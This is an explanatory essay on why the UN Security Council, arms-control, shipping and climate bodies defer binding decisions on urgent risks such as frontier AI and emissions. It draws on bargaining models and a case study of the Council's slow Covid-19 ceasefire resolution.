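# How Multilateral Bodies Defer Binding Decisions on Urgent Risks When Members' Interests Diverge

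## What a binding decision is and what counts as deferring one

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council met to discuss the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It had held meetings on AI in each of the three previous years. This was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, telling members that "the dangers are real and imminent". The meeting ended with no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish news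 report.

In international politics, governments often agree that a danger is pressing and keep discussing it without any of them taking on a new legal duty. This happens in talks on weapons, climate, shipping and AI, and in bodies with quite different constitutions. A council, in the broad sense, is any body of member states that takes collective decisions, whether a standing council, an assembly, a committee or a conference of treaty parties. A binding decision creates legal obligations for those states. A non-binding statement only expresses a position or a commitment, without creating legal obligations.

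### How a decision comes to bind

International law mostly binds a state to what it has agreed to. By joining the UN, each state agrees in advance, under Article 25 of the Charter of the United Nations, to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. A state that voted against a decision, or is not on the Council, has the same duty as a state that voted for it, so as few as nine votes can bind all 193 members. Security Council Report, a research organisation in New York, reads Article 25 together with Articles 48 and 49, which cover carrying out decisions and helping other members to do so, and with Article 103, under which Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

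Most of the Security Council's strong powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations, and Article 42 covers military action. The difference between recommending and deciding matters throughout the Charter. The General Assembly, where every member sits, may discuss almost anything, but on matters of substance it can only recommend. The notable exception is Article 17, which requires members to bear the expenses that the Assembly apportions among them.

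Even under Chapter VII, some texts create no duty. Article 40 allows the Security Council to "call upon" the parties to a conflict to comply with provisional measures, but whether such a call binds them is debatable. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* suggests, as only one possible reading, that it does not, because Article 39 refers to measures under Articles 41 and 42 but not Article 40.

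The International Court of Justice set out the usual test for whether a Security Council resolution is binding in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, and Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) builds its own guidelines on that opinion. The answer depends on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the members invoked and the surrounding circumstances, so no single word is decisive. The Court also rejected the view that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures. Article 25 stands outside Chapter VII, and Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would add nothing if it covered only those decisions. Under this test, members can adopt a text and then disagree about whether it binds them, and drafters who want to avoid a duty can choose from many verbs.

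Each state must consent to a treaty separately. Negotiators settle a text, a conference adopts it, and states sign it. Each state then usually ratifies it, confirming through its own constitutional procedure that it accepts the obligations. The treaty enters into force once enough states have consented, and only for them. Most of the process therefore comes after adoption, and it can stall for decades. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, for example, members were to make armed forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible" and then ratified. More than eighty years later, no state has concluded one.

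Some treaties have a shorter route. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the MARPOL pollution convention. An amendment to one of MARPOL's annexes takes effect for every party that does not object within a set period, unless the objectors are numerous enough, or own enough of the world's fleet, to block it. That period is at least ten months, and the amendment enters into force six months later. This is consistent with the sixteen months that PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) gives for a pending set of emissions rules. Because silence counts as acceptance, the vote to adopt an amendment comes close to being the binding decision, and opponents have good reason to fight the amendment at that stage.

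### Who has to agree

A decision rule sets the share of members that must consent, or not object, for a decision to pass. In the Security Council, every decision needs nine votes. On non-procedural matters, Article 27 also requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). By long practice, an abstention by one of the five does not block a decision, but a vote against, known as a veto, does. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *Council members are increasingly using votes to highlight their differences*, describe the votes on two rival drafts about Venezuela on 28 February 2019. The American draft received nine votes but failed because China and Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft received only four votes, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto.

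No veto applies to procedural matters in the Security Council, although these are also decisions under Article 27, according to the website of the handbook The Procedure of the UN Security Council. The Council can therefore hold a meeting on a danger much more easily than it can adopt a rule about it.

Consensus is adoption without a vote when no member formally objects. It requires less agreement than unanimity, since a government can dislike a text and still let it pass. For example, at the 2006 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, one delegation thought a decision on explosive remnants of war was too weak on humanitarian grounds. According to the United Nations record, the delegation neither joined the consensus nor opposed adoption.

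| Council | What a decision needs | Basis of the rule | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | UN Charter, Article 27 | Any permanent member, or any seven members who withhold their votes |
| CCW meetings | Consensus | The parties' practice under Rule 34 of their rules of procedure | Any party |
| IMO environment committee | A simple majority for ordinary decisions; two-thirds of the treaty parties present and voting for MARPOL amendments | The committee's rules; MARPOL, Article 16 | For amendments, more than a third of the parties voting |
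| UN climate conference | Consensus in practice; a three-fourths vote, as a last resort, to amend the convention | No agreed general voting rule; climate convention, Article 15 | In practice, any party that objects |
| European Council (EU heads of state or government) | Consensus unless the EU treaties provide otherwise; unanimity in most foreign and security policy | Treaty on European Union, Articles 15 and 31 | Any member, where consensus or unanimity applies |

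The CCW entry leaves out an old argument about whether the parties must decide by consensus. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on arms negotiations, pointed out that the conference's rules of procedure provide for votes in several situations. It added that Article 8 of the treaty does not use the word "consensus" where one would expect it, and has the parties adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself. The parties nevertheless use consensus by custom. Before the 2001 review conference, the preparatory committee asked the president to affirm that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote, according to a United Nations document.

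The parties also defer decisions on procedure. In 2023 they could not confirm their rules of procedure (United Nations, 2023), and the following year they met only in informal mode. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, blames Russia, which would confirm the rules only in exchange for restrictions on observers. Varella writes for a disarmament campaign and takes a side, but the 2023 report independently shows that the parties could fail to agree on the rules. In 2025 three regional groups failed at first to find anyone to chair the annual meeting. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the parties then endorsed a Ugandan ambassador through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal stands if nobody objects, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and handle only administrative and procedural business.

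The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), traces the central place of consensus in weapons talks to the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978, which told the body now called the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus. But the parties to the treaty banning cluster munitions can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority after first trying for general agreement, under rules of procedure that UNODA also publishes. The climate conference works by consensus for a different reason: its parties never agreed on the voting rule in their draft rules of procedure. Since their first session in 1995, they have applied the rest of the draft without it.

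### Deferral and what it is not

Deferral means keeping a matter open while putting off the binding decision on it. In October 2025, for example, IMO members had shipping emissions rules before them for adoption but adjourned instead, by a simple majority, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. By December 2026, the earliest possible adoption date had slipped into 2027. Opponents could have defeated the rules with little more than a third of the votes, whereas adjourning took more than half. This suggests that some states were willing to postpone the rules but not to defeat them.

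Refusing a binding decision is different from deferring one. On 18 September 2025 the United States vetoed a draft that demanded a ceasefire in Gaza and had the support of the other fourteen members, according to Global Issues' *Security Council*, a reprint of a UN News report. The veto ended the draft, but the Danish ambassador promised to keep working on the subject for as many meetings as it took. Whether a contested text is refused or deferred depends partly on its sponsors, who can insist on a vote they expect to lose. Sievers and Daws found that sponsors had begun to do this more often. Between 2010 and early 2019, predictable vetoes stopped twenty drafts and another nine fell short of the required votes, compared with fourteen and one in the decade before. Sponsors accepted these defeats because a vote makes members show their positions in public, which opponents may never have to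 do if the text is held back.

Dilution means weakening a decision until every member whose agreement is needed accepts it, then adopting it. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, a draft called for phasing out unabated coal power. In the final hours India, with support from China, asked to change this to "phase down", and the conference adopted the text with that change. The Glasgow text did not bind anyone to close a plant, but negotiators weaken binding texts in the same way. It is easy to miss what dilution removed, because the body still adopted a decision.

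Failure to comply differs from deferral because it can occur only once an obligation exists. CCW parties, for example, have already agreed to contribute towards the cost of their meetings, but some appear not to have paid. In 2024 the CCW's members agreed to urge all parties to honour their financial obligations, and the United Nations report of 2025 repeats that recommendation.

Real cases do not always fit these definitions. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons has a mandate, with a deadline, to work out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The parties made a decision when they agreed on that wording, but they also put off the question of whether the result would bind anyone. The Security Council's AI meeting of September 2026 is harder to classify. France had convened it as a briefing, so members were not avoiding a vote when they left without adopting a rule.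 The meeting counts as deferral only if a binding decision was a realistic option, and several governments would say it was not.

### Urgency and divergent interests

A danger is urgent when the harm grows while members wait, or when the chance to prevent it shrinks. A very serious danger is not urgent if it will be no worse and no harder to prevent in ten years. The Security Council heard both arguments for urgency in its September 2025 debate on AI. According to the UN transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of a closing window to shape the technology and asked members to act without delay. Lammy emphasized growth instead in Britain's statement, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, saying that AI capabilities had risen exponentially in the two years since Britain first brought the subject to the Council.

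Delay that raises costs can call for a different response from delay that removes the chance to act. A late rule on emissions still cuts later emissions, but at a higher total cost. If the chance to act has passed, a late rule may achieve nothing. A speaker who calls a danger urgent also does not necessarily want a binding decision. In the United Nations summary of the debate, Lammy named "resilience" as the way forward, and a state can build much of that at home.

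Members that jointly call a risk urgent may still want different things, and they often disagree over who pays. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the US State Department called the IMO's emissions rules a global carbon tax on shipping and consumers. According to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), a group of oil-producing states made a related complaint, saying that timelines should take account of the cost and availability of fuels and that the rules should not widen inequalities between countries.

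Some members may also gain more from delay than others. Some of the proposals to reopen the shipping rules could prolong the use of conventional marine fuels, according to Ship & Bunker, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the states in favour of reopening. In AI, the gain from delay is a lead over rivals. The day before the Security Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there, Arab News reported. A government that believes this has something to lose from a common limit, though this is an inference from its position and does not show that its other objections are insincere.

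A third disagreement is over whether the danger is real, or well enough understood to regulate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand and should share good practice instead of building a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Taken at face value, this is a reasonable case for waiting, because a rule written too early may address the wrong risk and then prove hard to change. Better evidence could narrow this kind of disagreement, but it would help much less in a dispute over who pays, where the parties may accept the same facts and still want someone else to pay.

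Urgency in this sense also differs from what a particular member loses in each period without a decision. A low-lying island state and an oil exporter can accept every finding in the same climate report and still face very different losses from another year of talks.

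## Why members who agree on the danger still wait

### What the decision rule allows

Suppose three members accept that the danger is real and have to decide how strict an international rule should be, on a scale where 0 means no limits and higher numbers mean tighter limits. Their ideal rules are 2, 5 and 9, and each member prefers whichever option is nearer to its ideal. The status quo is 4.

Under unanimity, the rule stays at 4, because the member at 2 rejects anything stricter and the members at 5 and 9 reject anything weaker. If two votes out of three are enough, the members at 5 and 9 can move the rule to 5. It then stays there, because the member at 5 would vote with the member at 2 against anything stricter and with the member at 9 against anything weaker.

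Now suppose a new technology makes the existing rule useless, so that the status quo drops to 0. The member at 2 will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from its ideal as 0 is. The other two would also prefer any rule in that range to none. Under unanimity, the members would now agree on a rule between 2 and 4, since all three would gain from tightening any rule below 2. A majority would still choose 5. The shock makes a unanimous decision possible, but only on a weaker rule that is at best as strict as the old one was before the shock.

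In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1995) introduced the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The term covers the five permanent members of the Security Council, and also every member of a council that works by consensus. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) describes how fewer outcomes could replace the status quo as veto players become more numerous or their positions move further apart.

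Extra veto players do not always change the outcome, however. Under unanimity, the member at 5 has no effect in the example, because the members at 2 and 9 would reach the same results without it. Adding a hundred more members between 2 and 9 would not change the results either. Adding one member at 1 would change them, because after the shock it would accept nothing stricter than 2. The outcome depends on how reluctant the most reluctant member is, and large councils are more likely to contain a very reluctant one.

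Tsebelis uses the European Union as an example of a changed decision rule. Member governments had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, even where the treaties allowed a qualified majority, meaning a set share of votes larger than half. The Single European Act of the late 1980s put qualified majority voting into effect. Hundreds of laws followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. The new rule was probably not the only cause, since the same governments had just committed themselves to a single market and wanted the laws to pass.

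The line of strictness leaves out time. After the shock, all three members prefer a rule at 3 to no rule. Nothing in the example stops them from adopting it the same afternoon, but real councils can spend years in this position.

### Holding out for better terms

The members at 2 and 9 both want a rule, but the member at 2 wants it set at 2 and the member at 9 wants it as close to 4 as possible. Each may refuse to sign, hoping the other will give way. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, after a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one drops out.

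Let V be the difference, for each member, between winning and conceding, and let c be what each member loses in every month without a rule. Waiting a little longer costs a member c per month. In return, the other side may concede in the meantime, which would be worth V. If the monthly chance of this times V were greater than c, the member would keep waiting. If it were smaller, the member would concede immediately. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both members follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing it, the two are equal:

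rate of concession × V = c

Each member therefore concedes at a rate of c/V a month. A concession by either one ends the dispute, so the combined rate is 2c/V and the expected delay is V/(2c) months.

With V = 12 and c = 1, each member has roughly a one in twelve chance of conceding in any given month, and the expected delay is six months. The dispute has a 37% chance of lasting longer than that and a 14% chance of lasting more than a year. Even after a year of deadlock, the expected wait is still six months. Each member has an even chance of winning 12, which is worth 6 on average, but expects to lose 6 while waiting. On average, then, the delay uses up everything the members are fighting over, and both would have done just as well by conceding on the first day.

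If c doubles to 2, the expected delay falls to three months. If the harm falls mostly on outsiders, such as people in poor countries or future generations, and each of the two governments loses only 0.1 a month, the expected delay is sixty months. As c nears zero, the expected delay grows without limit, however much the outsiders suffer, because the formula includes only the bargaining governments' losses. A government can therefore sincerely call a danger urgent and still hold out. A government that gains from delay, such as one that expects to keep a lead in AI, has no reason to concede.

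In this simple version, the member with the higher cost is more likely to win, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Suppose one member's cost rises to 3 while the other's stays at 1, and both know this. To keep the first member indifferent between waiting and conceding, the second must now concede three times as often. The first member therefore wins three times out of four.

Waiting makes sense if each side knows only how much delay hurts itself. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, a working paper published as an article in 1991, studied governments that let deficits and inflation grow even though everyone agreed that the policy had to end. In their model, two groups must split the tax increase that would end it, and the group that concedes pays more than half. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other.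 The group that suffers most concedes first. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other is not among the most vulnerable, until one of them expects another day of waiting to do it more harm than good.

In this model, delay requires both unequal burdens and uncertainty about which group suffers more. If everyone knew, the group that suffered more would concede at once because it could not hope to outlast the other. If the burden were split equally, neither group would gain from waiting, and they would also agree immediately. A more painful crisis brings agreement sooner. Cushioning people against it, for example by linking wages to prices, postpones agreement unless the cushioning itself makes inflation much worse. The equivalent in a council would be aid that makes a danger more bearable for the governments that have to decide. Such aid may be humane but still prolong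 the talks.

Alesina and Drazen also point out that the plan that finally succeeds often resembles one that failed earlier. Raymond Poincaré's successful French programme of 1926 was much like his 1924 programme, and Israel's government had previously rejected many parts of the plan it adopted in July 1985. The costs that built up in between might explain the timing, since better ideas cannot if the plans were so similar.

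Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, looked for this pattern in a large sample of countries. They found that governments were more likely to stabilize in times of crisis, just after taking office, when one party controlled both the government and a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. These findings fit the model, but the comparison with councils is weakest here, because an election can end a war of attrition within a country by giving power to one side, while no election gives one side control of the Security Council. A new government in an important member state can sometimes have a similar effect, however.

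### Bargaining harder over rules that last

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) applied the war of attrition model to treaties. Earlier theorists, who mostly worried about cheating, argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. Fearon pointed out that states must first agree on which of many possible deals to enforce, and that expecting a long future together makes this agreement harder to reach.

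This is because V grows with the life of the rule. Suppose better terms are worth 1 a month to the member that gets them. If the rule will last a year, V is 12 and the expected delay is six months, as above. If it will last ten years, V is 120 and the expected delay is five years, with the same monthly cost of waiting. These figures ignore that governments value distant gains less than immediate ones, but Fearon's model accounts for this. If two deals are worth x and y a year to a state that discounts the future at a rate r, the better deal is worth (x − y)/r more. As r falls, this difference grows and conceding next year becomes almost as good as conceding now, so both sides hold out longer.

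Fearon also worked out a version with private costs. In it, the better terms are worth 1 a year and each state's cost of having no deal lies somewhere between 1 and 2. A state with cost c holds out for a time

t = (1/r) × ln[c / (2(c − 1))]

If r is 10% a year, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 plans to hold out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 plans to hold out for about seventeen. The dispute ends as soon as the less patient state reaches its limit. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that both sides are patient, so the expected remaining wait grows.

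Standoffs can be short even when the future matters a great deal. In one of Fearon's examples, winning is 20% better than conceding and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, even in the equilibrium with the most delay.

Fearon's evidence comes mainly from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon also quotes a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give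 up this advantage without getting much in return. Dulles thought the arms race was worth the expense because the Soviet Union would have to give way first.

These cases show hard bargaining over lasting rules, but not that the rules' duration caused it. Fearon contrasts border disputes, which can last for generations, with joint interventions in currency markets, which governments arrange quickly. The two also differ in how much is at stake and how soon the benefit disappears. He calls his assessment preliminary and says it is hard to measure how much leaders discount the future.

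The war of attrition model also allows only two possible deals, whereas diplomats can usually split the difference. In standard bargaining models where any split is possible and all parties know each other's costs, they agree immediately. When costs are private, some models still produce long delays and others do not. The war of attrition model is therefore most convincing where the disputed point is hard to divide, or where a government would suffer serious political damage at home for changing its offer.

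Fearon's argument holds only if members expect the rule to be enforced. If they don't, they have little reason to fight over the terms, and may agree quickly on something vague or not negotiate seriously at all. This makes the evidence on failed talks hard to interpret. Researchers who study serious negotiations will mostly find disputes over terms, because where members saw no way to prevent cheating, serious negotiations probably never began.

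### Acting outside the council

Holding out is riskier when the other members can make a deal among themselves. Fearon notes that this risk makes waiting less attractive, at least for a state whose participation is not essential. When Britain slowed the talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own.

A powerful member may be able to act alone. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between a superpower and other states that have vetoes and different interests. In this model, the superpower's ability to act alone or with an ally can lead the others to accept agreements they would otherwise veto, although the superpower usually has to accept less than its ideal.

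The first example on the line of strictness, where the status quo is 4 and unanimity changes nothing, shows why. Suppose the member at 9 can impose a standard of 7 by itself, perhaps by closing its market to anyone who falls short, and that the trouble of doing so is as bad for it as moving one step further from its ideal. The member at 2 cannot prevent this, so it now compares any joint rule with 7 instead of 4, and prefers anything between 4 and 7 to the standard it would otherwise face. For the member at 9, acting alone is only as good as a joint rule at 6. All three members therefore gain from a joint rule between 6 and 7, which the member at 2 would have vetoed before.

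This works only if the threat is believable. If the member at 2 thinks the member at 9 is bluffing, it will refuse, and the member at 9 may then act alone and bear a burden that a joint rule would have spared it. Voeten finds that such uncertainty can lead to unilateral action that every member would have preferred to avoid. A threat to leave the council works similarly.

In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, Voeten (2005) explains why powerful states seek the Council's approval. Since at least the Gulf War of 1991, states have behaved as if failing to get it would harm their interests. Voeten argues that governments and citizens want political reassurance about where a military venture will lead, more than an independent judgment on whether it is right. If so, acting without approval has drawbacks even for the strongest member, which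 gives the others some bargaining power. Both studies concern the Security Council, and the second is specifically about military force, so they offer only an analogy for rules on emissions or technology.

Outside options can also prolong talks. A country that can protect itself with sea walls or national laws loses less from each month without an international rule, so it can hold out longer. Countries that cannot protect themselves are more likely to accept poor terms.

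### The case for waiting

In a war of attrition, each member already knows which rule it wants, and delay only hurts the group. If members do not yet know which rule is right, waiting can be the better choice.

Suppose a council has a draft rule that is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, adopting it now is worth 10, and adopting it a year later is worth 8 because of the harm done in the meantime. If it is wrong, adopting it does 8 worth of harm, for example because companies invest in the wrong equipment and no one can get the rule repealed. Adopting it now is therefore worth 1 on average (half of 10 minus half of 8). Now suppose a year of research would show whether the rule is right, so the council could wait and adopt it only if it is. That is worth 4 on average (half of 8). Waiting is better by 3, even though the danger may be real and delay makes it worse. Economists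 call this gain the value of information.

| What the council assumes | Average value of adopting the rule now | Average value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research settles the question, and a wrong rule is permanent | 1 | 4 |
| Research settles nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Research settles the question, but a late rule is worth nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Research settles the question, but members can repeal a wrong rule, so it costs only 1 | 4.5 | 4 |

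The argument is strongest in the first row, which often describes councils that need unanimity. Unanimity makes a rule hard to repeal as well as hard to adopt. If a rule turns out to address the wrong problem, some members may by then have an interest in keeping it, perhaps because their industries have already paid to comply while their competitors have not. One such member can block repeal. For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on whether one likes the status quo. A council that is unsure whether it would like a proposed rule therefore has reason to be careful about making it the new status quo.

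Members that want strict rules can also have good reasons to wait. After the shock in the first example, the status quo is 0 and the member at 2 would accept anything up to 4. If the council adopts a weak rule at 2.5, however, that member will block every attempt to tighten it. The member at 9 may therefore reject a weak rule now to keep the chance of getting 4 later. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime.

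Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, which gives members another reason to wait. A rule that a majority pushes through may leave out the states whose conduct causes the danger. Another year of talks that brings in the largest emitter could do more good than an immediate rule without it. This assumes that the largest emitter can be persuaded, and members can easily keep telling themselves that for a long time.

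Waiting for information is justified when members will learn something that could change their decision, and when the harm done while they wait is reversible or at least small compared with the damage from a wrong rule. Members who wait for this reason should be able to name the evidence that would change their vote, and someone should be collecting it. In a dispute over who pays, waiting mainly reveals which member the delay hurts most. In Alesina and Drazen's model, the members could avoid the delay and the harm it does by splitting the burden equally.

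The case for waiting is also weaker when members can adopt a rule that expires after a few years unless they renew it. The expiry date limits the damage from a mistake, as in the table's last row. By Fearon's reasoning, it should also speed up the talks, because less depends on terms that bind members for only a few years. However, if the rule requires costly investments that pay off over decades, companies may not make them because the rule might expire.

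### The Security Council and Covid-19

The Security Council's response to Covid-19 is a useful test because the members agreed on the danger and the final text was short. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. On 23 March, António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that countries could fight the virus. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution in support, and the Council adopted it on 1 July as resolution 2532. UNIDIR's *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020), a reprint of a UN report, puts the adoption 111 days after the WHO's declaration, though counting from 11 March gives 112. Members voted unanimously by mail, according to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2532 (2020)* (2020) record.

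The main dispute was over whether to mention the WHO. The United States accused the agency of favouring China and suspended its funding in April. It refused any reference to the agency in the resolution, while China insisted on one. In early May, the other members thought they had a compromise that mentioned only specialized health agencies, but the United States rejected that too. The version the Council adopted does not name the WHO.

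The United States and China could each veto the draft, but that does not explain why the Council took sixteen weeks. A text both could accept was available all along, because they differed only over a phrase that they could have dropped on the first day and eventually did drop.

A war of attrition fits the delay better. The value of winning (V) was considerable, since a mention of the WHO is hard to divide, as the failed compromise in May showed, and each of the two governments was defending its account of who was to blame for the pandemic. The cost of waiting (c) was small for both. They were losing people to the virus, but a ceasefire in Syria or Yemen would have done little to prevent that, and the people who stood to gain most from it lived in war zones and had no part in the dispute. This reading is plausible but hard to prove, because no one observed V or c and many combinations of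 the two could produce a sixteen-week delay.

Fearon's argument fits less well. The Council asked for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, and by his reasoning members should not bargain hard over something so brief. They could have been fighting over the WHO's standing, which would matter for years, but this explanation comes after the fact. Almost any delay would fit the theory if we had enough freedom to choose what the dispute was about.

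The general case for waiting does not apply here, because research could not have settled whether to mention the WHO, and deaths cannot be reversed. By the time the members voted, the pandemic had killed more than half a million people, according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020). After the vote, Guterres said that his ceasefire appeal had brought some positive results but that these had "since expired, in some cases broken down", quoted in Rome Reports' *UN Security Council's COVID-19 resolution* (2020). An earlier resolution might have helped some of those ceasefires last, although there is no way to know.

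The Council demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on its agenda and called on all parties to armed conflicts to observe a 90-day pause so that aid could get through, according to the United Nations (2020). The resolution's legal force is uncertain, despite the strong word "demanded". The Council found that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. That wording resembles the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement and falls short of the "threat to the peace" that Article 39 requires for enforcement. The Council also exempted military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups it had listed as terrorists, and set no penalty for those who kept fighting.

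In February 2021, the Council had to repeat its demand for a ceasefire, this time in a resolution about vaccines. If members had expected resolution 2532 to achieve little from the start, they would also have seen little harm in delaying it. The two governments' dispute over a phrase may therefore have lasted sixteen weeks more because they expected little from the resolution than because they valued the phrase highly.

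## Non-binding statements in place of binding decisions

Members who disagree about a rule can often still adopt a text that omits it. The Security Council's four main kinds of text, in descending order of legal weight, are resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, other resolutions, presidential statements and press statements.

### The Security Council's four kinds of text

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions, authorize force and place duties on every UN member. A resolution that does so needs nine votes and no veto. Its sponsors negotiate a draft and put the final version "in blue", the last stage before members vote in a formal meeting. In September 2025, the Council allowed states to turn a security mission in Haiti into a "Gang Suppression Force" for twelve months, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast*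 (2025). China, Pakistan and Russia had misgivings but abstained, so the resolution passed.

Non-binding Security Council resolutions need the same votes as binding ones and appear in the same series. Members use them to send observers to a country with its consent, recommend a new Secretary-General or make an appeal. In February 2025, the Council appealed for a swift end to the war between Russia and Ukraine, but the appeal put no clear duty on either country.

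Occasionally all fifteen Council members sponsor a draft together, and diplomats call the result a "presidential text". Sievers and Daws (2021), in *Resolution 2573 (2021) on protecting critical infrastructure is Council's latest 'presidential text'*, counted 23 of these among the 537 resolutions that the Council adopted unanimously from 2011 to 2021. They found that joint sponsorship signals strong political support but does not give the text more legal force.

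All fifteen Council members must consent to a presidential statement, but they do not vote on it. The president issues it in the Council's name at a formal meeting. Before 1994, some statements appeared as letters or notes and others only in the meeting record. Since then, they have had their own series, according to Sievers and Daws's *Trends in the manner of adopting Statements by the President* (2020). Presidents used to read every statement aloud. In July 2000, Jamaica's foreign minister, who had chaired a debate all day and had a diplomatic function to host, entered a five-page statement into the record without reading it. In 2019, presidents read out only six of fifteen statements.

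A press statement also needs all fifteen members to agree. The president usually reads it to journalists, and the UN issues it as a press release marked as not an official record. Security Council Report points out that the Council's rules of procedure mention neither kind of statement, so both rest on practice. Many press statements respond to a terrorist attack or the death of a head of state. Others convey political messages when time is short, and in 2011 members used one to request a report on the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa. But even an informal statement can be slow, and members once took more than six months to approve one on Sudan and South Sudan.

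The texts with less legal weight therefore need more agreement. A resolution can pass without the support of six members if no permanent member votes against it, but a single elected member can block either kind of statement. A statement is useful when a permanent member can accept the message but would veto a resolution because of what it might lead to. When members disagree about the message itself, a resolution may be easier to adopt, because opponents can abstain.

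Members who dislike a presidential statement can also let it through and then dissociate themselves from it, though no dissociation has ever invalidated a statement. In August 2015, Venezuela dissociated itself from two paragraphs about a transitional government in Syria (Sievers and Daws, 2015, *Dissociation by Venezuela from a presidential statement on Syria*).

### Fewer texts of every kind

The Council has adopted fewer resolutions and far fewer presidential statements since 2021. The figures below come from Security Council Report's review of 2021, its *January 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) and later forecasts, and, for press statements in 2021, the United Nations' *2022 Round-Up*.

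| Period | Resolutions | Presidential statements | Press statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 | 24 | 60 |
| 2022 | 54 | 7 | 67 |
| 2023 | 50 | 6 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 | 43 |
| 2025 | 44 | 8 | 34 |
| January–June 2026 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

The UN's own count for 2025, in *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report*, has one more press statement. The number of resolutions in 2025 was the lowest since 1991.

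From 2021 to 2025, resolutions fell by 23% and presidential statements by two-thirds. The Council issued many statements in 2021, but it had also averaged 22 a year from 2011 to 2020. Decision rules probably explain much of the steeper fall in statements. A resolution can pass with twelve votes in favour and three abstentions, but a statement needs every member's agreement. Members adopted 84% of resolutions unanimously from 2014 to 2023, but only 61% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026.

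Bahrain proposed both of the presidential statements that the Security Council issued in early 2026, which concerned the UN's cooperation with the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Members gave up on five other drafts, including ones on Somalia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the rule of law, in some cases after weeks of negotiation, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

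Permanent members cast eight vetoes on seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. In 2025, they cast four, two on Gaza drafts and two on amendments to the Ukraine resolution. According to the United Nations, that was the lowest level since 2021. In the first half of 2026, they vetoed only one draft, on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have let UN experts keep monitoring sanctions on Iran (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026), bringing the year's total to at least three vetoed drafts.

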